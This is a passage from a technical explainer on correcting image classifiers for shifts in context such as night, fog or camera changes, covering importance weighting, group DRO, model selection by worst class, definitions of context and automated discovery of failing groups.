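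Weighting can still work for photographs, as the traffic camera shows. When the share of night images rose from 10% to 40%, the average brightness of the sky pixel fell by one standard deviation, and thousands of other pixels changed too. Yet the weights are only 4 for night images and 0.67 for day images.

The bound doesn't apply in this form because the pixels are far from independent. D'Amour and colleagues' general bound grows with the correlation between features, and it doesn't necessarily tighten as features are added if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation. They also show that the developer only needs overlap in a summary of the features, as long as the summary keeps all their information about which side an example came from. For day and night, that summary is a single yes-or-no value. Overlap therefore depends on how many independent things changed, and the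 number of pixels is a poor guide to that. A new camera changes many things at once, so it is likely to be much closer to the case with 100 features than a change in the share of night images is.

If c covers rain, road surface and camera as well as darkness, p(x|y, c) is more likely to stay fixed, but each added attribute splits the groups further and makes the weights more unequal. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension in causal inference, which D'Amour and colleagues pointed out. Including more characteristics makes it more plausible that researchers have left out nothing important, but makes overlap less plausible.

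A common response is trimming, which discards examples that are very unlikely under the other distribution. According to D'Amour and colleagues, the share that remains can't exceed the error rate of the best source-target classifier divided by η. With 100 features, the error rate is 0.6%, so for η = 0.1 trimming must discard at least 93% of the images. The remaining images could plausibly have come from either source or target, so accuracy on them may be a poor guide to accuracy on the target as a whole.

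### Contexts that never occur in the source

Weighting only works for contexts that appear in the source. If the target has fog and the source doesn't, the weight for fog is a positive number divided by zero. Changing how much each source image counts can't produce a foggy one.

A rare context is almost as bad. Suppose foggy images make up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target. A source of 2,000 images then contains two foggy ones, each with a weight of 100, and together they carry a tenth of the total weight. The effective sample size falls to about 9% of the 2,000. If neither foggy image shows a bicycle, the weighted data contain no information about bicycles in fog.

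Weighting also fails when a class is missing, as in the earlier example of electric scooters. But every classifier has a list of the classes it can return, so somebody who knows the street can read "car, bicycle" and notice that scooters are missing. Context has no such list unless somebody writes one, and a list with the entries "day" and "night" doesn't show that all the images were taken in clear weather.

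In experiments too, balancing the data doesn't help with missing contexts. Yang and colleagues trained the layers that extract features separately from the final layer that assigns a class, and balanced the training data for one or the other. On datasets whose test images had attributes absent from training, accuracy on the worst group fell by 0.4 points whichever they balanced. Some methods improved accuracy on one of these datasets, Living17, by 3 to 5 points, but they didn't consistently improve it on the others.

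A classifier may still work in a context whose weight is missing. A network that has learned to recognise bicycles in heavy rain may recognise them in fog too. D'Amour and colleagues note that researchers in their own field can extrapolate to people without a counterpart if they assume the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Similarly, a developer could assume that recall in fog equals recall in rain. The developer couldn't confirm this with the source images, but could with about a hundred labelled images taken in fog.

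### Weights that fade during training

Weights can fail even when the developer knows them exactly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, so that one class counted up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the training images.

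The networks also agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since voting removes some of the randomness, but they suggest that even extreme weights mattered no more than the random start.

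Weights change a model when it is too simple to classify every training image correctly, because training then favours the images with higher weights. A large network can classify them all correctly, so this trade-off disappears. Training with the usual loss then keeps moving the boundary between the classes, and in the simplest networks it moves towards the position farthest from the nearest images on either side. Giving an image a weight of ten is the same as adding nine copies of it in the same place, which doesn't change that position. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, work this out formally for networks that can separate the training data.

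Byrd and Lipton's result helps explain why weighted training worked for Lipton and colleagues a year earlier. Lipton and colleagues stopped training after ten passes through the data, while some networks need up to 200 before their test accuracy settles. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that weights have an effect early in training that then fades. Real training always stops after a finite number of steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weights can still affect how well a network generalises at that point.

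In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large internal numbers in the network, preserved part of the effect of weighting. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton see a problem with relying on the penalty, because the effect of a weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the target.

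Discarding images worked better than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network predicted that class less often, and weighting did not undo the change. But discarding wastes data. If 10% of 2,000 images were taken at night, a developer would have to discard 1,600 of the 1,800 day images to raise the night share to 50%.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weighting loses its effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Let z be the margin of an image, or how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. The usual loss shrinks roughly like exp(−z) when the margin is large. Since 10 exp(−z) = exp(−(z − 2.3)), a weight of ten has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which becomes negligible as training continues and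 the margins grow without limit. If the loss shrinks like 1/z instead, a weight of ten has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten, which matters however large the margins are.

They tested such a loss on two tasks. The first was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training but equal numbers in the test. The second was to recognise blond hair in CelebA faces, where the mix of men and women within each hair colour changed between training and test. With weights, networks trained on the new loss were up to 9 points more accurate than those trained on the usual one. So weights can work in networks that fit every training image, for context as well as for classes.

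The best weights, however, differed from the true ratios. In the researchers' theoretical analysis of a simple label shift, the right weight was close to the cube of the ratio, or about 1,000 for a ratio of 10. In the experiments, they raised the ratio to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for faces. A developer who has estimated a weight of 5 for night images would still have to find the right weight by trial. Stopping training early also made weighting effective with either loss, and discarding images from the larger groups was a strong alternative to weighting.

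Fading affects class weights as much as context weights, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments used only class weights. For classes, the developer can leave training unchanged and correct the outputs instead, but this often isn't possible for context. If the shift leaves p(y|x) fixed, as an increase in night images in both classes can, the ideal outputs don't change. The network is bad at recognising bicycles in the dark, and multiplying its outputs by a ratio won't improve that.

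### Training for the worst group

If the developer has recorded the groups but doesn't know the target frequencies, there is an alternative to weighting for a particular target. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, prepares the classifier for any mixture of the groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the largest of the group averages:

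minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Here θ is the network's parameters and g is a group. The average loss on any mixture of groups can't be larger than the loss in its worst group, so an upper bound on the worst group's loss is also an upper bound on the average loss for every mixture.

The example classifier does worst on bicycles at night. Its accuracy on them is only 50%, and that is all we can guarantee for an unknown mixture of groups. A classifier that recognised 80% of bicycles at night and 88% of everything else would be less accurate on the source, at 87.6% compared with 92.5%, but its accuracy would never fall below 80%, whatever the proportions.

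Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an efficient way to train large networks this way. Each group starts with a weight. After processing some training images, the procedure raises the weight of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and uses them to update the network. The weights therefore depend on the network's loss on each group and don't require an estimate of the target.

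At first, group DRO failed for the same reason that ordinary weights lose their effect. The networks fitted every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with and without group DRO. The method began to help when the researchers kept the networks from fitting every image, either by stopping training early or by using an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times its normal strength.

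The table gives the results with the best settings for each method. "Group weights" means that training drew images from each group equally often.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

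Both methods greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. Most of the improvement came from equal group weights alone, which is good evidence that weighting for context can work. But on a text dataset, equal weights gave slightly lower accuracy on the worst group than ordinary training did, while group DRO improved it by 11 points.

These image datasets have only two classes and two contexts, and every training image's group is recorded. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. A group with no images has no loss to minimise, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the version Setpal and Liu used, every training bird had its usual background, so two of the four groups were empty and group DRO would have had nothing to balance. With 10,240 groups, most would be tiny, and the "worst" group could easily be three blurred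 or mislabelled pictures.

Sagawa and colleagues partly address the problem of small groups by adding C / √n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This gives small groups, which networks tend to memorise, more weight in training. With a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

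### Learned features and a small labelled sample

Another way to avoid ratios over whole images is to use the network to reduce each image to a few numbers and calculate the ratio for those. Dynamic importance weighting does this during training. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version, which requires a small sample of labelled target images as well as labelled source images.

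At each step, the method takes a batch of source images and a batch of labelled target images and calculates the network's loss on each image. It then adjusts the weights of the source images so that their weighted losses are distributed more like the losses on the target images, and trains the network on the weighted source images. The losses change as the network trains, so the method updates the image weights at every step.

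This reduces 120,000 numbers to one, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate but discards information. A bicycle at night and a badly cropped bicycle at noon may have the same loss, so if only night photos have become more common, both may gain weight. The other version of the method compares the network's features separately for each class. Its derivation assumes that these features preserve all the information in the image, which is unlikely when a network reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features. Both versions still require overlap.

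Fang and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They made half the training classes a fiftieth the size of the others and gave the method ten labelled images per class from the balanced target. The method reached 77% to 78% accuracy, compared with 66% for training on those 100 target images alone. The older version was equally accurate but took about three times as long. On ImageNet with 40% of the training labels made wrong, the new method reached 63% to 66%, compared with 58% for equal weights.

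These tests change class frequencies and labels but not context. They show that weights on learned features are practical for large networks, but not that the weights correct for changes in light, weather or camera.

The labelled sample may matter more than the features. Different shifts can produce identical images, as with the dogs with collars, and a developer can't tell such shifts apart without any target labels. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and proposes a method for two classes that needs no assumption about the type of shift. Individual target images don't need labels. Two small sets of them are enough if the developer knows the share of each class in both, such as 80% cars on one road and 30% on another.

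A small sample can still miss rare contexts. If fog makes up 1% of the target, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no fog. A sample that does contain fog will probably have only one or two foggy images, too few to estimate a weight for bicycles in fog.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Developers can also use classes as a rough substitute for contexts that nobody recorded. Networks trained with different settings, or stopped at different times, can have similar overall accuracy but very different accuracy on particular groups. To compare rules for choosing among such networks, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods. They measured how far each rule fell short of the ideal, which was to choose directly by accuracy on the worst group.

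Choosing the model with the best overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points over six datasets, while choosing the one with the best accuracy on its worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the reductions were 30.9 and 0.4 points. Selecting by worst-class accuracy requires labelled validation images but no information about context.

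It works because the recall of a class is an average over its contexts. In the example, bicycles have the lower recall because of the failures at night, so a model that recognises more bicycles at night will do better on its worst class. But the signal can be weak. If only 1% of bicycle images were taken at night, a fall in night recall from 50% to zero would lower bicycle recall by just half a percentage point. And if darkness hurts cars and bicycles equally, comparing classes won't reveal that darkness is the problem.

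Yang and colleagues' other results follow a similar pattern. Balancing the data for the final layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where an attribute was tied to a class, and by 11.9 points where some classes were rare. Where an attribute was merely rare, it made no difference, and balancing the data for the feature layers gained only 1.1 points. Classifiers with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision in the worst class, meaning that a larger share of the predictions for that class were wrong. Choosing a classifier by its worst class is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't adapt the classifier to a particular target or predict how accurate it will be there.

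### Recorded contexts and test scores

A recorded context with few values is nearly as easy to weight as a class. Weighting by day and night, for example, requires a day-or-night label for each source image and an estimate of how common each is in the target. The formula is the same as for classes, the same change in frequency causes the same loss of precision, and the effect of the weights fades in large networks for the same reason. The argument against weighting is much stronger for contexts that nobody recorded, that combine in thousands of ways, or that were absent from the source. A problem with thousands of classes, many very rare, would have some of the same difficulties.

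Developers can also apply the weights to test scores, where fading doesn't matter because no training takes place. Byrd and Lipton did this with class weights to simulate a label shift in the test set. For context, the developer counts each correct answer on a labelled source test set by the weight of its group. The test set of 2,000 images contains 1,710 correct answers by day and 140 at night. If night rises to 50% of each class, the expected accuracy on the target is

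(1,710 × 0.556 + 140 × 5) / 2,000 = 82.5%

This result matches the direct calculation from the recalls, and the developer gets it without labelling any target images. It depends on p(x|y, c) staying fixed, so it would be too optimistic if the new nights were also rainy and rain made bicycles harder to recognise.

The weighted estimate also has a larger margin of error, about 2.9 points compared with 1.2 for the unweighted accuracy, mainly because only 100 of the test images show bicycles at night. A developer who expects darker conditions could instead collect 500 images for each of the four groups. The test set would still have 2,000 images, but the margin would fall to about 1.4 points.

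## Why context is hard to specify

Before developers can weight images by context, somebody has to decide which contexts to record. Unlike classes, contexts don't come with a complete list. Many contextual attributes also have no agreed boundaries, most images have no record of them, and developers can't know beforehand which ones a classifier relies on.

### Lists, boundaries and records

Many things besides the label affect a traffic camera's pictures, including light, rain, fog, the camera's height and compression setting, dirt on the lens, roadworks, shop signs and cyclists' clothes. A developer who tried to list them all would also have to divide each one further. Rain can be light or heavy, for example, and the road stays wet after it stops. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that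 a description of one set of driving images is either trivial, such as "there are cars", or unmanageably long, so they describe only how one set differs from another.

A correction only has to account for attributes that changed and that affect the classifier's predictions, but the developer usually needs records of those attributes to identify them.

Vague boundaries cause errors even when the list is short. In the source test set from the earlier example, the classifier recognises 855 of the 900 bicycles by day and 50 of the 100 at night. Suppose 60 of the 900 "day" pictures show dusk, and the classifier recognises 45 of those. If the developer counts dusk as day, recall is 95% by day and 50% at night. If the developer counts dusk as night, recall for the same classifier and pictures is 96.4% by day and 59.4% at night.

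Now suppose that 50% of the bicycles in the target appear in full daylight, 20% at dusk and 30% at night. The estimate of recall on the target depends on the definition:

| How the developer counts dusk | Estimated recall for bicycles |
|---|---|
| As a separate context | 78.2% |
| As night, in source and target | 77.9% |
| As day, in source and target | 81.5% |
| As day in the source, as night in the target | 72.5% |

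The 78.2% figure is correct if the images within each of the three contexts look the same as before. The largest error comes from defining the contexts differently for the source and target images, which can easily happen if people sort the source images by eye and the target images by clock time. Adding a separate category for dusk solves the problem here, but recall for dusk is then estimated from only 60 images, and the line between dusk and night is still vague.

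Some attributes, such as the time and the camera number, can be recorded automatically, but others require somebody to look at the picture. Recording 20 attributes for 10,000 images takes 200,000 judgements, or about 170 hours at three seconds each. Many projects could manage that, and software can do some of the work, but only for attributes that somebody has thought of.

It is also hard to tell which attributes a classifier relies on. Suppose every bicycle in the source data appears beside a white cycle-lane line. One network may recognise the wheels and another the line, and both may reach 95% accuracy. They differ only on pictures of bicycles without a line, which the source data doesn't contain. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds to encourage classifiers to rely on the background, so researchers know that classifiers trained on it tend to do so.

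### Two definitions of context for the same photographs

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, show how much depends on the definition. They observe that researchers have used "context" for relations between objects, for backgrounds and for experimental settings, among other things. They describe the design of a test for unusual contexts in three steps:

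1. Find some extra information C that is available for many or all of the images.
2. Choose a rule φ that uses C to mark each image as out of context (φ = 1) or not (φ = 0).
3. Test the classifier only on images with φ = 1 and, optionally, train it only on images with φ = 0.

Many existing tests fit this scheme. In Waterbirds, C is the background, and φ = 1 if the background doesn't match the kind of bird. In the wildlife photographs from WILDS, C is the camera number, and φ = 1 for cameras outside the training set. In another WILDS dataset, C is the date, and φ = 1 from 2013 onwards. The scheme makes the choice of C and φ explicit, but it can't show which choice is right.

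Madras and Zemel then applied two definitions of context to one dataset, COCO, which contains photographs of everyday scenes with outlines around the objects and five human-written captions per picture. An extension, COCO-Stuff, adds outlines for surroundings such as grass and sky. For each of 171 kinds of object or surroundings, the task is to say whether a picture contains it.

One definition uses objects that often occur together. An object C is a context cue for Y if it tends to take up more of the picture than Y does when Y is present:

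A(C, Y) = average of [area of C − area of Y] over pictures that contain Y

If A(C, Y) is above a threshold α, C counts as a cue. Suppose that in pictures with cows, grass covers 40% of the area on average and cows cover 15%. Then A(C, Y) is 25 percentage points, far above the 5-point threshold that Madras and Zemel use, so grass is a cue for cows. Area is a rough measure of how easily a network can detect something. If the cue were harder to detect than the cow, the network would gain little by relying on it.

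A "hard positive" is a picture that contains the object but in which all the object's cues are absent or very small. A "hard negative", such as an empty pasture when the task is to find cows, contains a large cue but not the object.

The other definition uses the overall scene, which Madras and Zemel call the "gist". A language model turns each picture's captions into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The average of these lists over all training pictures with cows represents a typical cow scene. A picture with a cow is a hard positive if its captions are far from this average, and a picture without one is a hard negative if its captions are close to it. Madras and Zemel set the cut-off so that both definitions select the same number of pictures for each task.

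The two definitions give different results for some photographs of cows. A photograph of cows standing on pavement is a hard positive by the co-occurrence definition because there is no grass, but not by the overall-scene definition, because cows are the main subject. Another photograph shows a giraffe with several white cows behind it on a grassy field. Its captions are about the giraffe, so the overall scene is unusual for cows, but the photograph is ordinary by the co-occurrence definition because there is grass. Both photographs could reasonably count as showing cows in an unusual context.

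Training methods also ranked differently on the two pictures. Compared with ordinary training, group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst-performing group, did better on the cows on pavement and worse on the cows behind the giraffe. The resulting model depended less on grass, which helps when grass is missing but not when grass is a correct clue.

### What the two definitions change

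For the full comparison, Madras and Zemel chose 12 tasks, including cars, bowls, boats and cows. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen picture with the object a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC on hard examples, averaged over the 12 tasks, with the result for Waterbirds alongside:

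| Training method | COCO, co-occurring objects | COCO, overall scene | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 |
| Class weights | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.657 |
| Environment weights | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 |
| Group robust optimisation | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 |

Group robust optimisation improved on ordinary training by 0.046 when co-occurring objects defined the hard examples, but by only 0.023 when the overall scene did. This is probably because the researchers formed the environments by splitting each task's pictures by whether the object was present and whether its strongest cue was. That split follows the co-occurrence definition closely and the overall scene only loosely. In Waterbirds, where the environments are exactly the backgrounds that make the test hard, the gain was 0.238. Madras and Zemel conclude that datasets like Waterbirds may overestimate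 how well such methods work.

The comparison between the definitions is somewhat uneven because the researchers picked the 12 tasks for ordinary training's especially poor performance on the hard examples of the co-occurrence definition, which left more room for improvement there. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Under the co-occurrence definition, group robust optimisation raised the AUC for cars from 0.769 to 0.891 but lowered it for cups from 0.870 to 0.825.

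AUC also limits what the table shows about class weights. Only 1% to 10% of the pictures in each task contain the object, and Madras and Zemel chose AUC because it is insensitive to this imbalance. Suppose a classifier gives a picture with a cow a 30% chance of containing one and a picture of an empty field a 10% chance. Multiplying the odds by ten, as a correction for class frequencies might, raises these chances to 81% and 53%. With a 50% cut-off, the classifier now finds the cow but also reports one in the empty field. The AUC does not change, because the picture with the cow still ranks above the empty field.

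The gain of 0.005 from class weights therefore means that they barely improved the ranking. They may still have changed how many cows the classifier found at a given cut-off. On Waterbirds, class weights reduced the error rate in the worst group from 40% to 36%, while the AUC got worse.

### Contexts built from annotations

A developer could avoid choosing a single definition by using every annotation available. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) did this with Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs in which people have labelled the objects. For each class, it formed one subset of pictures per annotation, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". This produced 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, with an average of about 200 pictures per subset.

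These subsets cover 1,853 contexts. Of these, 1,702 are the presence of another object, 114 are attributes such as colour or material, and 37 are general settings such as indoors or rainy. "Context" in MetaShift therefore mostly means which other objects are in the picture, because that is what the annotators recorded. The 12,868 subsets are fewer than 2% of the roughly 760,000 possible pairs of a class and a context. Liang and Zou discarded subsets with too few pictures, for instance fewer than 25, so rare contexts are missing even if somebody annotated them.

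The contexts also overlap. Many pictures of a cat with a sink also show a tap, so a change in one usually brings a change in the other. Liang and Zou measure the overlap between two contexts by dividing the number of pictures they share by the number in the smaller context. If 100 cat pictures show a sink, 40 show a tap and 30 show both, the overlap is 30 / 40 = 0.75. They connect overlapping contexts in a graph and use the graph to calculate a distance between any two contexts.

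This distance turned out to be useful. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with all the training cats near sofas or beds. The test pictures were 129 dogs near shelves. Only the training pictures of dogs varied:

| Surroundings of the training dogs | Distance from the test pictures | Dogs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
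| Benches and bicycles | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

When the training dogs were on boats and the cats were on sofas, the network apparently learned to associate furniture with cats. Ordinary training also became less accurate as distance increased in the other three tasks, such as telling elephants from horses. So an incomplete, overlapping list of contexts can still help predict where a classifier will do badly, though it can't help with attributes that nobody annotated. The annotations also didn't lead to a reliable remedy, since none of the four specialised training methods Liang and Zou tried was consistently best at large distances.

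### Separating factors without labels

Some researchers have hoped to avoid annotation by letting a network discover the contexts from the images. The network would turn each image into a short, "disentangled" list of numbers, each of which follows one "factor of variation", such as brightness or distance. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that images alone can't guarantee this result.

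A small example shows why. Suppose that pictures of bicycles vary in only two ways, brightness b and distance d, which are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two other numbers:

u = (b + d) / √2

v = (b − d) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same normal distributions. Anyone who knows u and v can calculate b and d, so u and v describe each picture just as completely. Whether bicycle pictures vary by brightness and distance or by u and v, the same pictures therefore appear with the same frequencies. Even an unlimited number of pictures wouldn't show which pair is the "real" one.

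The difference matters to the developer because a network that had found u and v would represent one change in the light as two. For example, if a picture with b = 1 and d = 1 brightens to b = 2, u changes from 1.41 to 2.12 and v from 0 to 0.71. A group of pictures with high u would also mix very bright ones with very distant ones.

Locatello and colleagues prove this for any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that each new number depends on all the original factors, without changing the overall distribution. The proof doesn't cover factors that depend on each other, as rain and darkness often do, but the researchers expect a similar result there.

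Methods may work in practice despite the theorem, because real images have structure that a method's assumptions may happen to fit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven datasets of simple objects. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those networks without labels for the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that measures of disentanglement sometimes differ in what counts as separated.

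Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. A fixed traffic camera films the same street at noon and at midnight. If the developer tells the network that both pictures show the same buildings, the network can attribute the difference between the pictures to the light. Locatello and colleagues say that such relations between images are often available in video.

### Telling stable features from misleading ones

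A developer might try only to identify the features that keep the same relation to the label when the context changes, without separating every factor. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is also impossible if the data come from several environments and nobody has recorded which environment each image came from.

Their example has a label and two features, each with two possible values. Think of the features as the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. In the pooled data, shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%, and errors in one are independent of errors in the other. Half the images come from environment A and half from environment B. At least two histories fit these data:

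| | Shape matches label in A | Shape matches label in B | Colour matches label in A | Colour matches label in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Both rows average 75% for shape and 85% for colour, and the pooled images are identical. A developer with a record of the environment can see which feature is stable, but no method can identify it from the pooled images alone, just as nobody could tell from the dogs' collars whether the number of dogs had changed. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data with misleading features, a different process, in which at least one of those features is stable, could have produced the same data.

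They then built both versions with handwritten digits and tested several methods in a new environment, where the misleading feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Uses recorded environments | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
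| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference infers the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary network. It did well when shape was stable, the version researchers usually test, but very badly when colour was stable. It succeeded in the usual test because it relied on an assumption that happened to be true there. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every recorded environment, did well in both versions.

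A person would choose shape without any record of environments, because they know that the shape of a digit makes it a 3 or an 8. The pixels and labels don't contain this knowledge about the task. It is easy to supply for digits or bicycles, but harder for an X-ray, where a doctor may not know whether a faint pattern comes from the disease or the scanner.

The extra information can be a variable that often comes with an image, such as its time or location, rather than a full list of environments. Lin and colleagues use such variables to divide the data into environments. Under conditions they state, this is enough to find the stable features, and in their experiments it worked about as well as knowing the true environments. But the variable has to be related to whatever changed, so the time of day is unlikely to help if the change is a scratched lens on one camera.

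### Finding failing groups automatically

These theorems concern methods that learn from the images and labels alone. Models trained on images and text have outside knowledge, since they have learned from captions that people distinguish brightness from distance. Developers may therefore be able to use these models to find and name the contexts in which a classifier fails.

Such a group is usually called an "error slice". *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines it as a coherent part of the data on which a classifier consistently underperforms. It calls an attribute an "error attribute" if, within a class, images with the attribute have a much higher error rate than images without it. In the running example, night is an error attribute for bicycles because the error rate is 50% at night and 5% by day. The paper studies medical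 images and also uses reports and other records.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several methods recover failing groups that are already known. For each known group, it took the best-matching discovered group and counted how many of that group's ten most typical images belonged to the known group. One of the methods tested was Domino, an older method that groups images with the help of a model trained on pictures and text. Another was the paper's own method, also called CB-SLICE, which works only on "concept bottleneck" networks. These networks first predict a list of named attributes and then predict the class from those attributes.

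| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | Domino, concept bottleneck | CB-SLICE, concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 62% | 83% |
| CelebA faces | 61% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs from MetaShift | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| Digits with added colour | 44% | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE recovered most of the known groups, but it picked attributes from a list it was given. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 descriptions of bird parts as well as the backgrounds, so the method didn't have to discover that backgrounds matter. It couldn't have identified water as the problem if "water" hadn't been on the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate annotations, including ones that can describe the failure.

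It did find a new failure in Waterbirds, a group of landbirds that the network misclassified as waterbirds. The network had also wrongly labeled these birds "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background alone didn't explain the mistakes, because around 80% of landbirds on water were classified correctly. Even in a dataset built around one misleading attribute, a network can fail because of a combination of attributes that the designers didn't plan.

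Older methods sometimes gave plainly wrong names to groups of misclassified images. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, one method gave "native" and Domino gave "man". Konforti and colleagues attribute such errors to the separate language models that produce the descriptions, which have no access to how the classifier reached its answer.

A name can also fit a group of images without identifying why the classifier fails on them. Suppose it rains in 400 of the 1,000 bicycle pictures, equally often by day and at night. Forty of the rainy pictures were then taken at night, and the classifier misses the bicycle in 20 of them. Software that groups these 20 mistakes could reasonably describe them as "bicycles in the rain". But the classifier recognises 90.5% of all bicycles in the rain, the same as without rain. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that classifiers which do badly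 on a discovered group often do no worse than usual on the complete set of images that fit its description.

The remedy is to treat each name as a hypothesis and test it on all the images it covers. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes possible causes of failure, a vision-language model finds the matching objects, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase with the proposed cause. The test can catch wrong names, but the method can still miss causes that the language model never proposes.

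Tests on known groups may also make the methods look better than they are. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that such tests only measure whether a method can find errors that somebody has already annotated. Developers need these methods to find errors that nobody has annotated.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tried a method without a fixed list of attributes on more difficult material. A model represents each test image as a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the average for the image's class. The average over all beagles should represent a beagle, so the remainder should mostly represent the surroundings. The method then groups similar remainders, and a language model describes in five words what ten images from each group have in common.

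On photographs of 93 dog breeds, the method could identify disturbances the researchers had deliberately added. On images of military vehicles, it grouped the images by surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. Such images are rarer in the models' training data, and their surroundings vary less. If every tank in a set stands in snow, the average tank includes the snow, and subtracting that average removes the context the developer is looking for. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up human inspection but the results don't yet justify full automation.

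All these methods need labelled images that the classifier has misclassified, so they can't reveal failures in contexts missing from the test set.

### Describing differences in words

When unlabelled target images are available, software can compare them with the source images and describe the difference, which people find hard to do. In the study by Olson and colleagues, where few participants noticed the neckties, only 15 of 60 noticed that more of the faces had beards or moustaches.

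Truetsch and colleagues built AD-Diff Bench, a test of this ability that uses traffic images. It contains pairs of image sets that show the same kind of object with one known difference, such as parked cars and stopped cars with a driver inside. In their main method, a model takes 20 images from each set and proposes ten differences, then does this twice more with new samples. Another model then scores and ranks all the proposals using every image in both sets.

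The first-ranked description was correct for 73% of the pairs from web searches and 56% of the pairs taken from real driving data and sorted using human annotations. For the driving pairs, a correct description was among the top five 78% of the time. These scores are approximate because a language model judged the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with a human on about 80% of them. The researchers used only models with publicly available weights, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

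In these tests, nearly every image in a set showed the difference. To imitate real data, Truetsch and colleagues added unrelated images to both sets. Accuracy fell little until about half the images were unrelated, then fell quickly. None of the methods could reliably describe very rare differences.

The sampling step explains part of this. Three rounds of 20 images give the model at most 60 target images, and it can't propose anything that doesn't appear in them. Ambulances make up 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one of the driving datasets, so the chance that a sample of 60 includes one is about 0.3%. Larger samples would help but require more computation.

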